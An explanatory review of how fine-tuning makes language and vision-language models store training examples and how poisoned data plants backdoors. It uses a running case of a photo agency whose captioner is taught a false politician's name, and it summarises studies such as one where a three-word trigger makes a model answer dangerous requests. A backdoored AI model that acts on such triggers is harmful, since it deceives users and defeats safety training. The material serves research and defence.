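# Memorisation of fine-tuning data as a safety vulnerability in language and vision-language models

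## What are fine-tuning, memorisation and data poisoning?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, usually to fit it to one job. Suppose a picture agency wants software that captions press photographs in its house style. It downloads an open vision-language model (VLM), a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can answer in text about pictures. The agency fine-tunes the model on 20,000 captioned photographs collected from freelancers and public datasets. Somebody has planted forty of these photographs, all showing the same politician with a caption that names a different one. After training, the model captions landscapes and football matches as well as the agency had hoped, but it gives that politician the wrong name in photographs outside the dataset.

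Researchers call the forty pairs poisoned examples and the practice data poisoning. It is harder to say how much of the wrong naming comes from memorisation, in the sense that the model has stored the forty pairs, and how much comes from ordinary learning, partly because "memorisation" has several meanings.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that follows in the training text. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1. An optimisation algorithm then shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats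 this many times over the dataset.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to pairs of a prompt x and a desired answer y. In the notation of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the loss for one pair comes to

L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. The prompt stands only behind the bar: the model conditions on it and receives no score for predicting it. Nothing in the formula depends on whether y is true, harmless or typical of the dataset. A planted caption therefore acts on the weights by the same rule as an honest one, and if the original model gave its words a low probability, its loss starts high.

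Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to reduce this. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. It saves memory by keeping the rank r, the number of columns in B and rows in A, small. In GPT-3, the largest model they tested, a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 hold about 98,000 in total. Adapting only two kinds of attention matrix at that rank shrank the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model, and adding BA to W₀ afterwards gives a model of the original size and speed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) still describes LoRA as a commonly used method. LoRA's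 small files, called adapters, are easy to share, which affects who can tamper with a model.

### The parts of a vision-language model

*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes the dominant design as a pre-trained encoder attached to a pre-trained text model through a "connector". Given one of the agency's photographs, the image encoder cuts it into small square patches and turns them into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what the patches show. In the set-up of *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 256 of these vectors, called visual tokens. The connector then converts the vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. It can be as simple as a single matrix that multiplies the encoder's output, as in LLaVA, the model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*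 (2023). Finally, the language model processes the visual tokens together with the words of the question and produces an answer token by token.

Visual instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on instructions about pictures. In LLaVA's version, the loss covers only the assistant's answers and the points where they should stop. The picture is part of the condition x, so the model never has to predict it. The first stage of training updated only the connector, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. The second updated the connector and the language model together, using 158,000 instruction examples. The encoder stayed frozen in both stages.

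Later recipes vary in which parts they leave fixed. *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, used a newer LLaVA whose connector is a two-layer network. *Read Before You Use* (2026) fine-tuned two models from the open Qwen3-VL family, described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

| Recipe | Image encoder | Connector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual Instruction Tuning*, stage 1 | frozen | trained | frozen |
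| *Visual Instruction Tuning*, stage 2 | frozen | trained | trained in full |
| *OnceSelect* | frozen | trained | LoRA |
| *Read Before You Use* | frozen | frozen | LoRA |
| *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, alignment stage | frozen | trained | frozen |
| *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, later pre-training | trained | trained | trained |

The last row is large-scale training by the model's developer, which uses about a trillion tokens in its first stage alone. Brown and colleagues describe a general shift from freezing the encoder to updating it, and some recent developers train it from scratch or leave it out. Someone who adapts a finished model with a modest dataset will more often use a method like those in the middle rows.

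This choice limits which parts of the system poisoned data can change. If the encoder stays frozen, it turns the politician's photograph into the same vectors before and after fine-tuning. The forty planted pairs can then change only the connector or the language model, and so only what the system does with those vectors.

### What "memorisation" can mean

In its strictest sense, memorisation means copying. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects the definitions in use. One of the most common splits a training example into a beginning and a continuation, and counts the example as memorised if the model outputs the exact continuation when given the beginning. Other definitions accept near-copies and set a threshold on the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn the output into the original. Xiong and colleagues call exact copies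 verbatim memorisation and near-copies approximate memorisation. If the agency's model were given the first few words of a planted caption, completing it word for word would be verbatim memorisation, and completing it with a word or two altered would be approximate memorisation.

A second use of the word "memorisation" concerns detection. In membership inference, an investigator tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data, in the simplest case by checking whether the model's loss on it is suspiciously low. The model need not output anything resembling the example. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that any example that can be extracted was in the training set, but not every training example can be extracted. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports cases with a membership inference score of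 0.97 and an extraction rate of zero. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) adds that even when an attack succeeds on an example, the model is not necessarily more likely to generate it than would be expected from the data distribution alone.

VLMs can also memorise details of images in this second sense, even when training doesn't require it. In an experiment in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers placed a "favorite number" in photographs and trained a VLM only to identify the person shown. The number was irrelevant to the task, and the loss did not include predicting the image. Yet the number affected the model's loss on the naming task, and membership inference clearly detected this effect.

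In *Memory Makes The Poison*, Ho, Epa and colleagues use "over-memorisation" for something different, the tendency of a fine-tuned VLM to repeat concepts from its fine-tuning data where they do not belong. This produces hallucinations, which are descriptions of things the picture does not show. The agency's model would over-memorise in this sense if it kept putting the planted name under the wrong portraits, whether or not it ever reproduced a planted caption in full.

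Evidence for one of these senses is not necessarily evidence for another. A model might recite a planted caption when given its opening words but still name the politician correctly in a new photograph, because users of the captioning tool don't supply those words. It might also misname him every time without being able to reproduce a single caption. The last sense is the most disputable as a kind of memory, because a model that gives the wrong name for a new photograph has extended the planted pairs to an image it never trained on, which many people would call generalisation. Xiong and colleagues list how to separate useful generalisation from memorisation among the field's open questions.

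Another definition, counterfactual memorisation, comes closer to what an investigator of poisoning wants to know. It is the difference that a particular training example makes to the model's predictions, compared with a model trained without it. A strict test takes a lot of compute because it needs a new training run for every example, so researchers leave out whole subsets at a time.

### Poisoned examples, triggers and backdoors

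A poisoned example is a training example that someone planted to change the trained model's behaviour. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction as two functions. One adds a trigger to the input, such as a word or a visual mark, and the other replaces the correct answer with the attacker's. The attacker applies both to a chosen part of the data. A model trained on the result behaves normally on clean inputs but gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. This conditional behaviour is called a backdoor. The review traces the idea in deep networks to a 2017 demonstration with digital stickers on images of stop signs.

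Triggers no longer have to be small, fixed marks like stickers. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) find triggers that are long text templates, themes, or cues that work across languages, and suggest thinking of a trigger as any condition on the input.

The agency's case involves no added mark, because the politician's ordinary face is enough. *Semantic Shield* (2024) distinguishes targeted poisoning, which aims at specific examples, from a backdoor, which an attacker can apply to any image by adding the trigger. In practice, a backdoor with an artificial trigger has no effect until someone submits an input containing the trigger, whereas the wrong name appears whenever an innocent user submits that politician's photograph.

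Fine-tuning can damage a model without a trigger or an attacker. Li and colleagues use "safety alignment drift" for broad changes in what a model refuses, and in their tests entirely benign fine-tuning examples could weaken the safety behaviour of models trained to follow instructions. So if a fine-tuned model answers a request it used to refuse, that alone does not show that its fine-tuning data was poisoned.

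The standard measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the agency tried 100 new photographs of the politician and the model gave the planted name for 80 of them, the rate would be 80%. This figure means little without a comparison to a model fine-tuned on clean data, which might already confuse the two men occasionally. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Fendley and colleagues distinguish attacks that aim for a fixed output, such as a particular word, from attacks that aim for a property of the output, such as the presence of an insult. Measuring success for the second type requires some kind of judge to decide whether the output has the property.

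Anyone at the agency who knew both politicians could have spotted the forty captions. In clean-label poisoning, every planted image appears to a person to match its text, so proofreading the captions would not find the poisoned examples. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) attacked VLMs this way in *Shadowcast*, using poisoned images that look ordinary.

### Who can plant examples, and what they control

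Someone who only uses a finished model can change only its input, which is a different kind of attack from poisoning. Poisoning requires earlier access, and the people who have it differ considerably in what they can do.

Contributors to shared datasets have the least control. They choose the pictures and words they contribute, but not the rest of the data, the base model or the number of passes over the dataset, and they may not know who will train on it. Li and colleagues say that access to training data without access to weights is the most common assumption in the research literature. They consider it realistic because organisations often gather instruction data from crowd workers and open-source communities, and vetting it is difficult. The agency's freelancers are in much the same position, except that they know their customer.

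An outside contractor hired to write all 20,000 captions would be better placed, even though it does not run the training. It sees the whole collection, knows the house style and the purpose, and can pick the examples where a false caption is least likely to be noticed.

Customers of fine-tuning services control the entire dataset. The provider keeps the weights on its own machines, the customer uploads examples, and in the usual black-box arrangement the customer sees only the tuned model's outputs. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues) links the rise of these services to the huge amounts of data and computation multimodal models require. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) warns that providers have little or no control over what customers upload. The customer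 may be a victim who bought a bad dataset in good faith, or an attacker who uploads examples to get answers that the provider's model would refuse. An attacker will not help the provider filter out those examples.

Publishers of base models hold the most power, since they can tamper with both the weights and the training procedure. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, to distinguish it from data poisoning. One method that Li and colleagues review, BadEdit, edits selected layers directly and needs only about 15 samples. Another prepares a model so that its backdoor appears only once the user fine-tunes it on their own data, though its developers tested it only on models of up to three billion parameters. Publishers of LoRA adapters have the same kind of power, but less of it. In slides on the website of the US standards body NIST, Vassilev likewise warns that open models make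 backdoors possible. In all these cases the agency's own photographs could be free of tampering, so a successful attack would be little evidence of whether its model had memorised them.

Experiments sometimes exceed the limits of the attacker they describe. Fendley and colleagues observe that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test the attack on it beforehand. This is plausible for a contractor who works closely with the agency, but much less so for a stranger who adds forty pictures to a public dataset.

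## How does fine-tuning make a model store single examples?

### What one example does to the weights

Suppose the false name in the caption of one of the picture agency's forty planted pairs is a single token, and the original model gives it a probability of 0.01, for a loss of about 4.6. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The gradient of the loss is how fast the loss changes as each score changes. For each token, it equals the token's probability, minus one if that token comes next in the training text. Training moves the scores against the gradient, so the false name gets an upward push of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and every other token gets a downward push equal to its own probability. If the model had given the politician's real name a probability of 0.8, that name gets most of the downward push.

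As the false name becomes more probable, the push on it shrinks, to 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.98. It never reaches zero, so further training keeps raising the name's probability even when it is already high.

The same push reaches the weights. In its last layer, the model computes a token's score by multiplying a row of weights w, which belongs to that token, by a vector h, which represents the photograph and the words so far. One step of gradient descent on this token changes the row to

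w + η(1 − p)h

where η is the learning rate and p the token's probability before the step. In another context, which the model represents by a vector h′, the score of the false name then rises by η(1 − p)(h · h′). The product h · h′ is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The step therefore favours the false name strongly for the planted photograph, somewhat less for another portrait that the model represents in a similar way, and hardly at all for a landscape. Earlier layers follow a more complicated rule, but their gradients start from the same differences between the model's probabilities and the training text.

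The loss now falls more slowly on rare examples than on common ones. Thousands of accurate captions share a style, so a training step on one lowers the loss on many others, and the weight updates they produce soon become small. No accurate caption makes the false name easier to predict, and any that give the politician's real name make it harder. The planted pairs therefore keep a high loss and continue to change the weights after most of the dataset has stopped contributing much.

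This usual argument that surprising examples pull hardest is correct about the push on a token, but it does not show that a model stores those examples most readily. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They fine-tuned three small models for a single pass over a million sequences of 128 tokens, and repeated this for six kinds of text, including emails, code and web pages. A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens of it, produced the next 50 exactly. They excluded sequences that the original model could already complete. Before fine-tuning, they had also measured how surprising each sequence was to the original model and how much one gradient step on it lowered its loss.

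On average, the memorised sequences were less surprising than the rest, and their loss fell by a larger fraction in that one step. For code, mathematics, books and web pages, loss fell unusually fast for 39% to 78% of the memorised sequences, compared with other sequences that started at a similar loss, and unusually slowly for only 1% to 10%.

The two findings are compatible. A surprising token causes a large update, but its probability starts low and has to rise a long way, and the model can copy a 50-token passage exactly only if every token becomes likely enough. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, likewise reports that simpler text with lower entropy is easier to memorise. The pattern may not hold inside a very uniform dataset. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned a model on short medical reports and found no correlation between how surprising a report was beforehand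 and how well the model completed it afterwards. If Borkar and colleagues are right, though, a false name in an otherwise ordinary caption is easy to store, because it adds only one or two surprising tokens to words that the model already predicts well.

### From likelier tokens to a whole answer

A small drop in loss can turn a text that the model almost never produces into one that it produces most of the time. Suppose a planted answer is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.5. If the model samples from these probabilities, the chance of it producing the whole answer is 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. At 0.98 per token, the chance is 0.98²⁰, about 67%. The average loss per token has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.02, but the chance of an exact copy has risen about 700,000-fold.

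Many tests instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. The model then reproduces the training text perfectly if it gives each correct token a probability above 0.5. An attacker also seldom needs 20 tokens. A false name of three tokens has a 12.5% chance of appearing if each token has a probability of 0.5, and a 73% chance if each has a probability of 0.9. The agency's model could therefore misname the politician regularly long before it could reproduce a caption.

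### How researchers measure storage

The simplest membership inference treats a low loss as evidence that a model trained on a text, so it wrongly flags text that is easy for any model to predict. Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, an early study of fine-tuning, by dividing the original model's probability for a text by the fine-tuned model's. A low ratio means that fine-tuning has made the text much more likely. They set the cut-off so that it wrongly flagged no more than 10% of texts outside the training set, then reported the share of training texts it caught, which would be about 10% by guessing.

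Prefix completion, the test that Borkar and colleagues used, is more demanding because the model has to write the text out. A thief of private fine-tuning data would also rely on it, with or without a tampered base model. The result depends heavily on how much of the text the tester supplies. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, fine-tuned StarCoder2, a family of programming models, on 20,000 files of Java code. The smallest model completed 63.1% of the passages that occurred more than three times in those files when given a 100-token prefix, and 81.5% when given a 250-token prefix.

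Carlini and colleagues proposed a more sensitive measure, exposure, in 2019. The investigator plants a made-up secret, known as a canary, in the training data. After training, the investigator ranks the secret by probability among all the secrets of the same form that could have stood in its place:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

A six-digit number has a million candidates, so the maximum exposure, at rank 1, is log₂ of a million, or about 19.9. A secret that the model has not stored at all typically ranks around 500,000, which gives an exposure of 1. Rank 1,000 gives about 10. Each additional point of exposure halves the rank. Exposure can therefore detect a secret that the model has begun to store but would still almost never write.

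### Epochs and copies

An epoch is one pass over the dataset. If an example occurs twice and training runs for three epochs, the model trains on it six times. In the agency's case, the forty planted captions differ in wording but use the same false name. Over three epochs, the model trains on each caption's wording three times and on the link between the politician's face and the false name 120 times.

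Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for 20 epochs. They compared the success of a membership inference attack with perplexity on held-out text, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on. At first, prediction improved while memorisation rose. In the next phase, which they called "memorization only", prediction on new text stayed about the same while the attack identified more and more of the training examples. Overfitting, where prediction on new text gets worse, began only after that. A developer who watches held-out performance, as most do, would therefore see nothing wrong while the model was storing individual examples.

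Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, confirmed this on larger models, with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters. They trained on at most 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs, and counted an example as memorised if the model completed 20 tokens of it exactly. Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before either held-out perplexity or task performance was at its best. Without countermeasures, the rate averaged 12.2% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 25.7% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

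Duplication within the dataset has an even clearer effect. Salerno and colleagues grouped passages by how often they occurred in the fine-tuning files, and tested the models before and after three epochs. The figures are the share of passages that the models completed exactly when given 100 tokens.

| Occurrences in the data | 3 billion parameters, before | after | 15 billion parameters, before | after |
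|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 23.7% | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 45.1% | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| more than 3 | 26.3% | 63.1% | 30.0% | 60.9% |

The columns for the original models show that about half of the 4.9% in the first row is code that the smaller model could already complete before fine-tuning, presumably because Java is so repetitive. In the first three rows, fine-tuning increased memorisation more in the larger model. Only the last row supports Salerno and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models are more prone to storing fine-tuning data. The first three rows agree with Slack and Al Moubayed, and with Borkar and colleagues, who found that a tenfold increase in model size multiplied the memorisation rate by 2.5 to 6.8, depending on the dataset.

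Borkar and colleagues found much lower rates of memorisation after fine-tuning for only one epoch on a million sequences. In one of their models, the rates ranged from 0.015% for web pages to 4.6% for emails. Even then, which sequences the model memorised depended largely on repetition. They matched memorised sequences with others that had almost the same starting loss and the same drop in loss after one step. The memorised sequences shared far more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. Among mathematical texts that the model learned quickly, for instance, the eight-token phrases in memorised texts had a median of about 4,700 matches, compared with 35 for texts that the model had not memorised.

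It is doubtful that a model can copy a truly unique text after a single exposure. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* and conclude that verbatim memorisation takes a non-trivial amount of repetition, and that apparent cases of learning from one exposure are often reconstructions of templates or common patterns. But Borkar and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Schwarzschild and colleagues that repetition alone cannot account for which secrets a model memorises in supervised fine-tuning.

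### Loss on prompts, and differences between tasks

Another factor is where in the example the secret stands. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where the loss covers only the answer, the prompt still shapes the vector h, so each update ties the answer to the prompt. Some developers compute the loss over the whole text instead. The formula then gains a second sum:

L = − Σₛ log P(xₛ | x₁, …, xₛ₋₁) − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

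Every prompt token xₛ now contributes its own gradient, as the answer tokens do, and with enough repetition the model can reproduce the prompt. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants synthetic secrets in fine-tuning data, makes the same distinction between a secret in the input, which only supplies context, and a secret in the answer, which the model is directly trained to predict.

A model trained on answers alone can therefore learn to act on a backdoor trigger phrase in the prompt without learning to produce the phrase. If the loss also covered the prompt, the model would learn both. This difference in what the loss covers also limits what we can learn about chatbots and captioning tools from several experiments in this section. Mireshghallah and colleagues and Borkar and colleagues trained their models to predict whole texts, so their results apply to text that the loss covers.

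A model can memorise parts of a prompt even when the prompt is left out of the loss, as the experiment with irrelevant numbers placed in photographs showed. How much it memorises seems to depend on the task. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same model, T5-base, on several tasks, gave it the beginnings of training inputs, and used a plagiarism detector to check whether its output contained material from the rest of those inputs. The rate of such matches rose from 14.0% before fine-tuning to 22.3% after for news summarisation, and from 1.6% to 8.3% for medical dialogue. It stayed near zero for sentiment classification, reading comprehension and translation. The gap between summarisation and classification remained when they trained one model to summarise a set of customer reviews and another to classify the same reviews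 as positive or negative.

Their explanation is that a summary has to carry over much of the input, so the model must learn more of the input's features, whereas a few words are enough to tell whether a review is favourable. This is plausible, but most of the increase for summaries was paraphrase, and exact copying rose by only 0.65 percentage points. Slack and Al Moubayed found the same ordering of tasks with a smaller gap. In their largest model, the figures were 20.8% for question answering, 26.5% for summarising and 29.7% for following instructions.

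Zeng and colleagues looked for leaked inputs, so their near-zero rates for classification don't show that classifiers are safe from poisoning. A classifier that had stored every planted label would still have passed their test, because the label "positive" contains none of the review's text.

### Which weights can change

Fine-tuning fewer weights ought to leave less room for single examples. The early results were not so tidy. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared full fine-tuning of GPT-2 with training only its head, the last layer, which produces the scores, and with training adapters of an older type than LoRA, small extra layers inserted between the existing ones. They planted fifty copies of a sentence containing a six-digit number and measured its exposure:

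| Part trained | Trainable parameters | Emails | News text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 124.4 million | 1.42 | 7.03 | 1.32 |
| Head only | 38.6 million | 10.78 | 12.0 | 10.77 |
| Large adapters | 7.1 million | 14.54 | 12.40 | 2.02 |
| Small adapters | 0.9 million | 0.83 | 4.54 | 0.44 |

An exposure of 1.42 means the number ranks about 370,000th out of a million, and 14.54 means it ranks about 40th. Mireshghallah and colleagues stress the leakage from the head, and membership inference on Wikipedia supports them, identifying 81.6% of training texts after head-only training and 19.2% after full fine-tuning. They suspect that the number of trainable weights and their position next to the output both contribute. But neither factor explains well why the large adapters, with less than a fifth of the head's parameters, had the highest exposure on two of the three datasets.

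Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, reached the opposite conclusion, also with GPT-2. They had each fine-tuned model generate 1,000 texts from an almost empty prompt and searched these for plagiarism of the training data. When every training text occurred 20 times, more than half of the output after full fine-tuning paraphrased one of them. After LoRA or "head-only" training, the rate stayed close to zero. The results conflict partly because Wang and Li used "head-only" for training that also updated the last two blocks of the network. The method of measurement also matters, because fine-tuning can make a text far more probable without it appearing among 1,000 samples generated from an almost empty prompt.

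LoRA models do reproduce training data when given a better prompt. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues, 2025) mixed real medical records into the fine-tuning data, repeating some of them ten times, and prompted the models with up to 500 tokens from a record. The experiments mainly used federated learning, where several institutions train one model without pooling their data, but ordinary training gave similar results. With little loss of accuracy, LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten but did not eliminate it.

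Savine's experiment shows where in the network a LoRA adapter stores training examples. The attention layers of a language model use four types of matrix. Query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point, and value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. Savine fine-tuned Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, on about 3,000 medical reports averaging 36 tokens, adapting one type of matrix at a time. He scored membership inference by the chance that a training report is rated more likely to come from the training set than a report from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. At rank 1, the smallest possible, the score was 0.68 for the query or key matrix, 0.77 for the output matrix and 0.80 for the value matrix. At rank 4, all four scores were slightly higher, in much the same order. When he adapted all four types together,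 the score stopped rising at around rank 50.

Leaving the value and output matrices out of fine-tuning may reduce performance on the task. Savine points out that these matrices contributed most to performance in the original LoRA experiments. The leakage experiments measured how much private text a model reveals, often 50 tokens at a time, and none of them tested a planted falsehood. A LoRA adapter too small to hold a medical record may still have ample room for a three-token name.

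### Text that was in the model already

A fine-tuned model may also recite text that was not in its fine-tuning data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages in an author's style. In the most informative version, all the training passages came from Haruki Murakami's novels. The researchers then gave the models summaries of passages from other authors' books, generated 100 attempts at each passage, and measured how much of each book the attempts reproduced in runs of at least five words, excluding phrases already in the summary.

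Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% of a book on average, and never more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on Murakami's work alone, the average across books and models was 48.5%. Around three quarters of that was in runs of five to nine words, so the average overstates the copying. In some cases, though, the copying was clearly extensive. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

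The fine-tuning data cannot have supplied the text of *Coraline*, so the model must have stored it during pretraining. Two further tests support this. In the first, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, made the model reproduce about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories made it reproduce very little. In the second, Liu and colleagues used Llama 3.1, whose developer publishes the model both before and after its training as an assistant, and found that this training had suppressed the books' text without deleting it. The raw model's output covered up to 92% of a book, the assistant's between 10.5% and 24.5%, and that of the assistant fine-tuned on Murakami between 49.7% and 80.3%.

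Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Salerno and colleagues tested their largest model on code from its pretraining data, and fine-tuning it on other Java files reduced the share it could complete from 54.9% to 23.5%. They started from a base model, which had no suppression to undo, while Liu and colleagues trained theirs on a task very close to recitation. Either difference could explain the opposite results, but neither team tested which one does.

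The Llama result shows that comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can mislead anyone investigating poisoned data. A model that can recite a passage only after fine-tuning may have memorised it earlier, in pretraining. Borkar and colleagues discarded whatever the original model could already complete, but a completion test would not have revealed text that the model had memorised and was suppressing. Invented secrets avoid this problem because they cannot have been in the pretraining data. The agency's false captions are an example: if somebody invented the pairing of face and name, the model can only have learned it from the forty planted pairs. A planted example that gets a model to answer a dangerous request is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the information in the answer during pretraining. In that case, the planted data only had to change whether the model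 gives it out.

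## How many planted text examples does it take to change a model's behaviour?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned examples largely decides whether a backdoor takes hold in a text-only model, and that their share of the training data hardly matters. Earlier studies of poisoned text often reported only the percentage, but this one varied the number and the percentage separately. Forty of the picture agency's 20,000 photographs have false captions, which is 0.2%. If the agency bought enough photographs to have 200,000, the same forty would be only 0.02%, but this would give it little protection if the finding also holds for models trained on captioned photographs.

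### Counting poisoned examples in fine-tuning

Their main fine-tuning experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters that normally refuses dangerous requests. The planted behaviour was to answer such a request whenever a certain three-word phrase followed it. Each training set mixed three kinds of data:

- harmless instructions with ordinary answers;
- "clean harmful" examples, which pair a dangerous question without the trigger with a refusal;
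- poisoned examples, which pair a dangerous question plus the trigger with a full answer.

The researchers always included as many clean harmful examples as poisoned ones, so a set of 10,000 with 100 poisoned examples also held 100 refusals and 9,800 harmless exchanges. The refusals mean the model has to use the trigger to tell the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Without them, it could lower its loss by answering every dangerous question, whether or not the trigger was there.

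Souly and colleagues took three measurements of each model, all of which an attacker wants to be high. The attack success rate is the share of dangerous questions with the trigger that the model answers. Clean accuracy is the share it refuses when the trigger is absent. Near-trigger accuracy is the share it refuses when the question contains a phrase similar to the trigger. If near-trigger accuracy were low, the model would have learned to respond to more than the intended trigger, such as any odd phrase, and ordinary users might set off the backdoor by accident.

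Each training run lasted one epoch and used between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, with the poisoned ones shuffled in at random. The results are medians of five runs. For a given number of poisoned examples, attack success was almost the same at every dataset size. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, answered 96% of triggered questions. Its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy 93%. It lost some general ability, scoring 75% on a set of easy science questions where the original model scored 95%. But a model fine-tuned without any poison scored only 50%, so a developer comparing the two fine-tuned models would have had no reason to suspect the poisoned one.

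When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public service, it showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models. They also gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a milder backdoor, which made it answer in German when the trigger appeared. Attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

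The number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the size of the dataset, but it does depend on the learning rate. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate sixteenfold, the German backdoor needed 20 poisoned examples instead of 90 to pass 80%. Someone who contributes to a shared dataset does not control the learning rate and cannot know in advance how many examples will be enough.

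The Llama experiment also did not test whether adding more refusals would dilute a backdoor. It shows that adding unrelated clean data does little, because only the number of harmless exchanges increased as the datasets grew, while the number of refusals stayed equal to the number of poisoned examples. In a real safety dataset, the number of refusals would probably grow too.

### The arithmetic of dilution

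Suppose an attacker plants 250 examples in a dataset of 10,000, and the same 250 in a dataset of 1,000,000. Training runs for one epoch in batches of 32, as in the Llama experiment.

| | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| Batches in one epoch | 313 | 31,250 |
| Poisoned examples per batch, on average | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Batches with at least one poisoned example | about 174 | about 249 |
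| Clean examples per poisoned example | 39 | 3,999 |

Each weight update averages the gradients of a batch of 32 examples, so a poisoned example contributes one thirty-second of its batch's update in either dataset. More updates contain poison in the larger dataset (about 249, compared with about 174 in the smaller one) because fewer poisoned examples land in the same batch.

The extra data does put more clean batches between one poisoned update and the next, about 125 instead of one or two. Each clean batch probably undoes little of a poisoned batch's effect, because an update mainly affects texts that the model represents similarly to those in the batch, and a recipe request without the trigger has little in common with a dangerous question that includes it. If each clean batch undid much of that effect, the extra data would defeat the attack.

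Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to their results. For Llama, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the formula comes to

attack success = 0.86 · n^(−k), where k = 0.86^β

With no poison, k is 1 and success is close to zero. As β grows, k shrinks towards zero, and n raised to a power near zero is close to 1 however large n is. With 250 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 86% in both datasets. Reaching 80% takes about 32 poisoned examples among 10,000 and about 35 among 1,000,000, so a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about three more.

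A dataset of a million examples is outside the range they tested, and they warn that other formulas could fit the same points. As printed, their formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo predicts that 32 to 37 examples are enough to reach the 80% mark, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90. The formulas are more useful for showing how slowly the required number grows than for predicting the number itself.

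### The same pattern in pretraining

The largest test of the constant-count finding was in pretraining, which uses far more data than fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which random tokens followed a trigger, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. For the two smaller models, they also tried half and twice as much text. They ran each setting three times, training 72 models in total.

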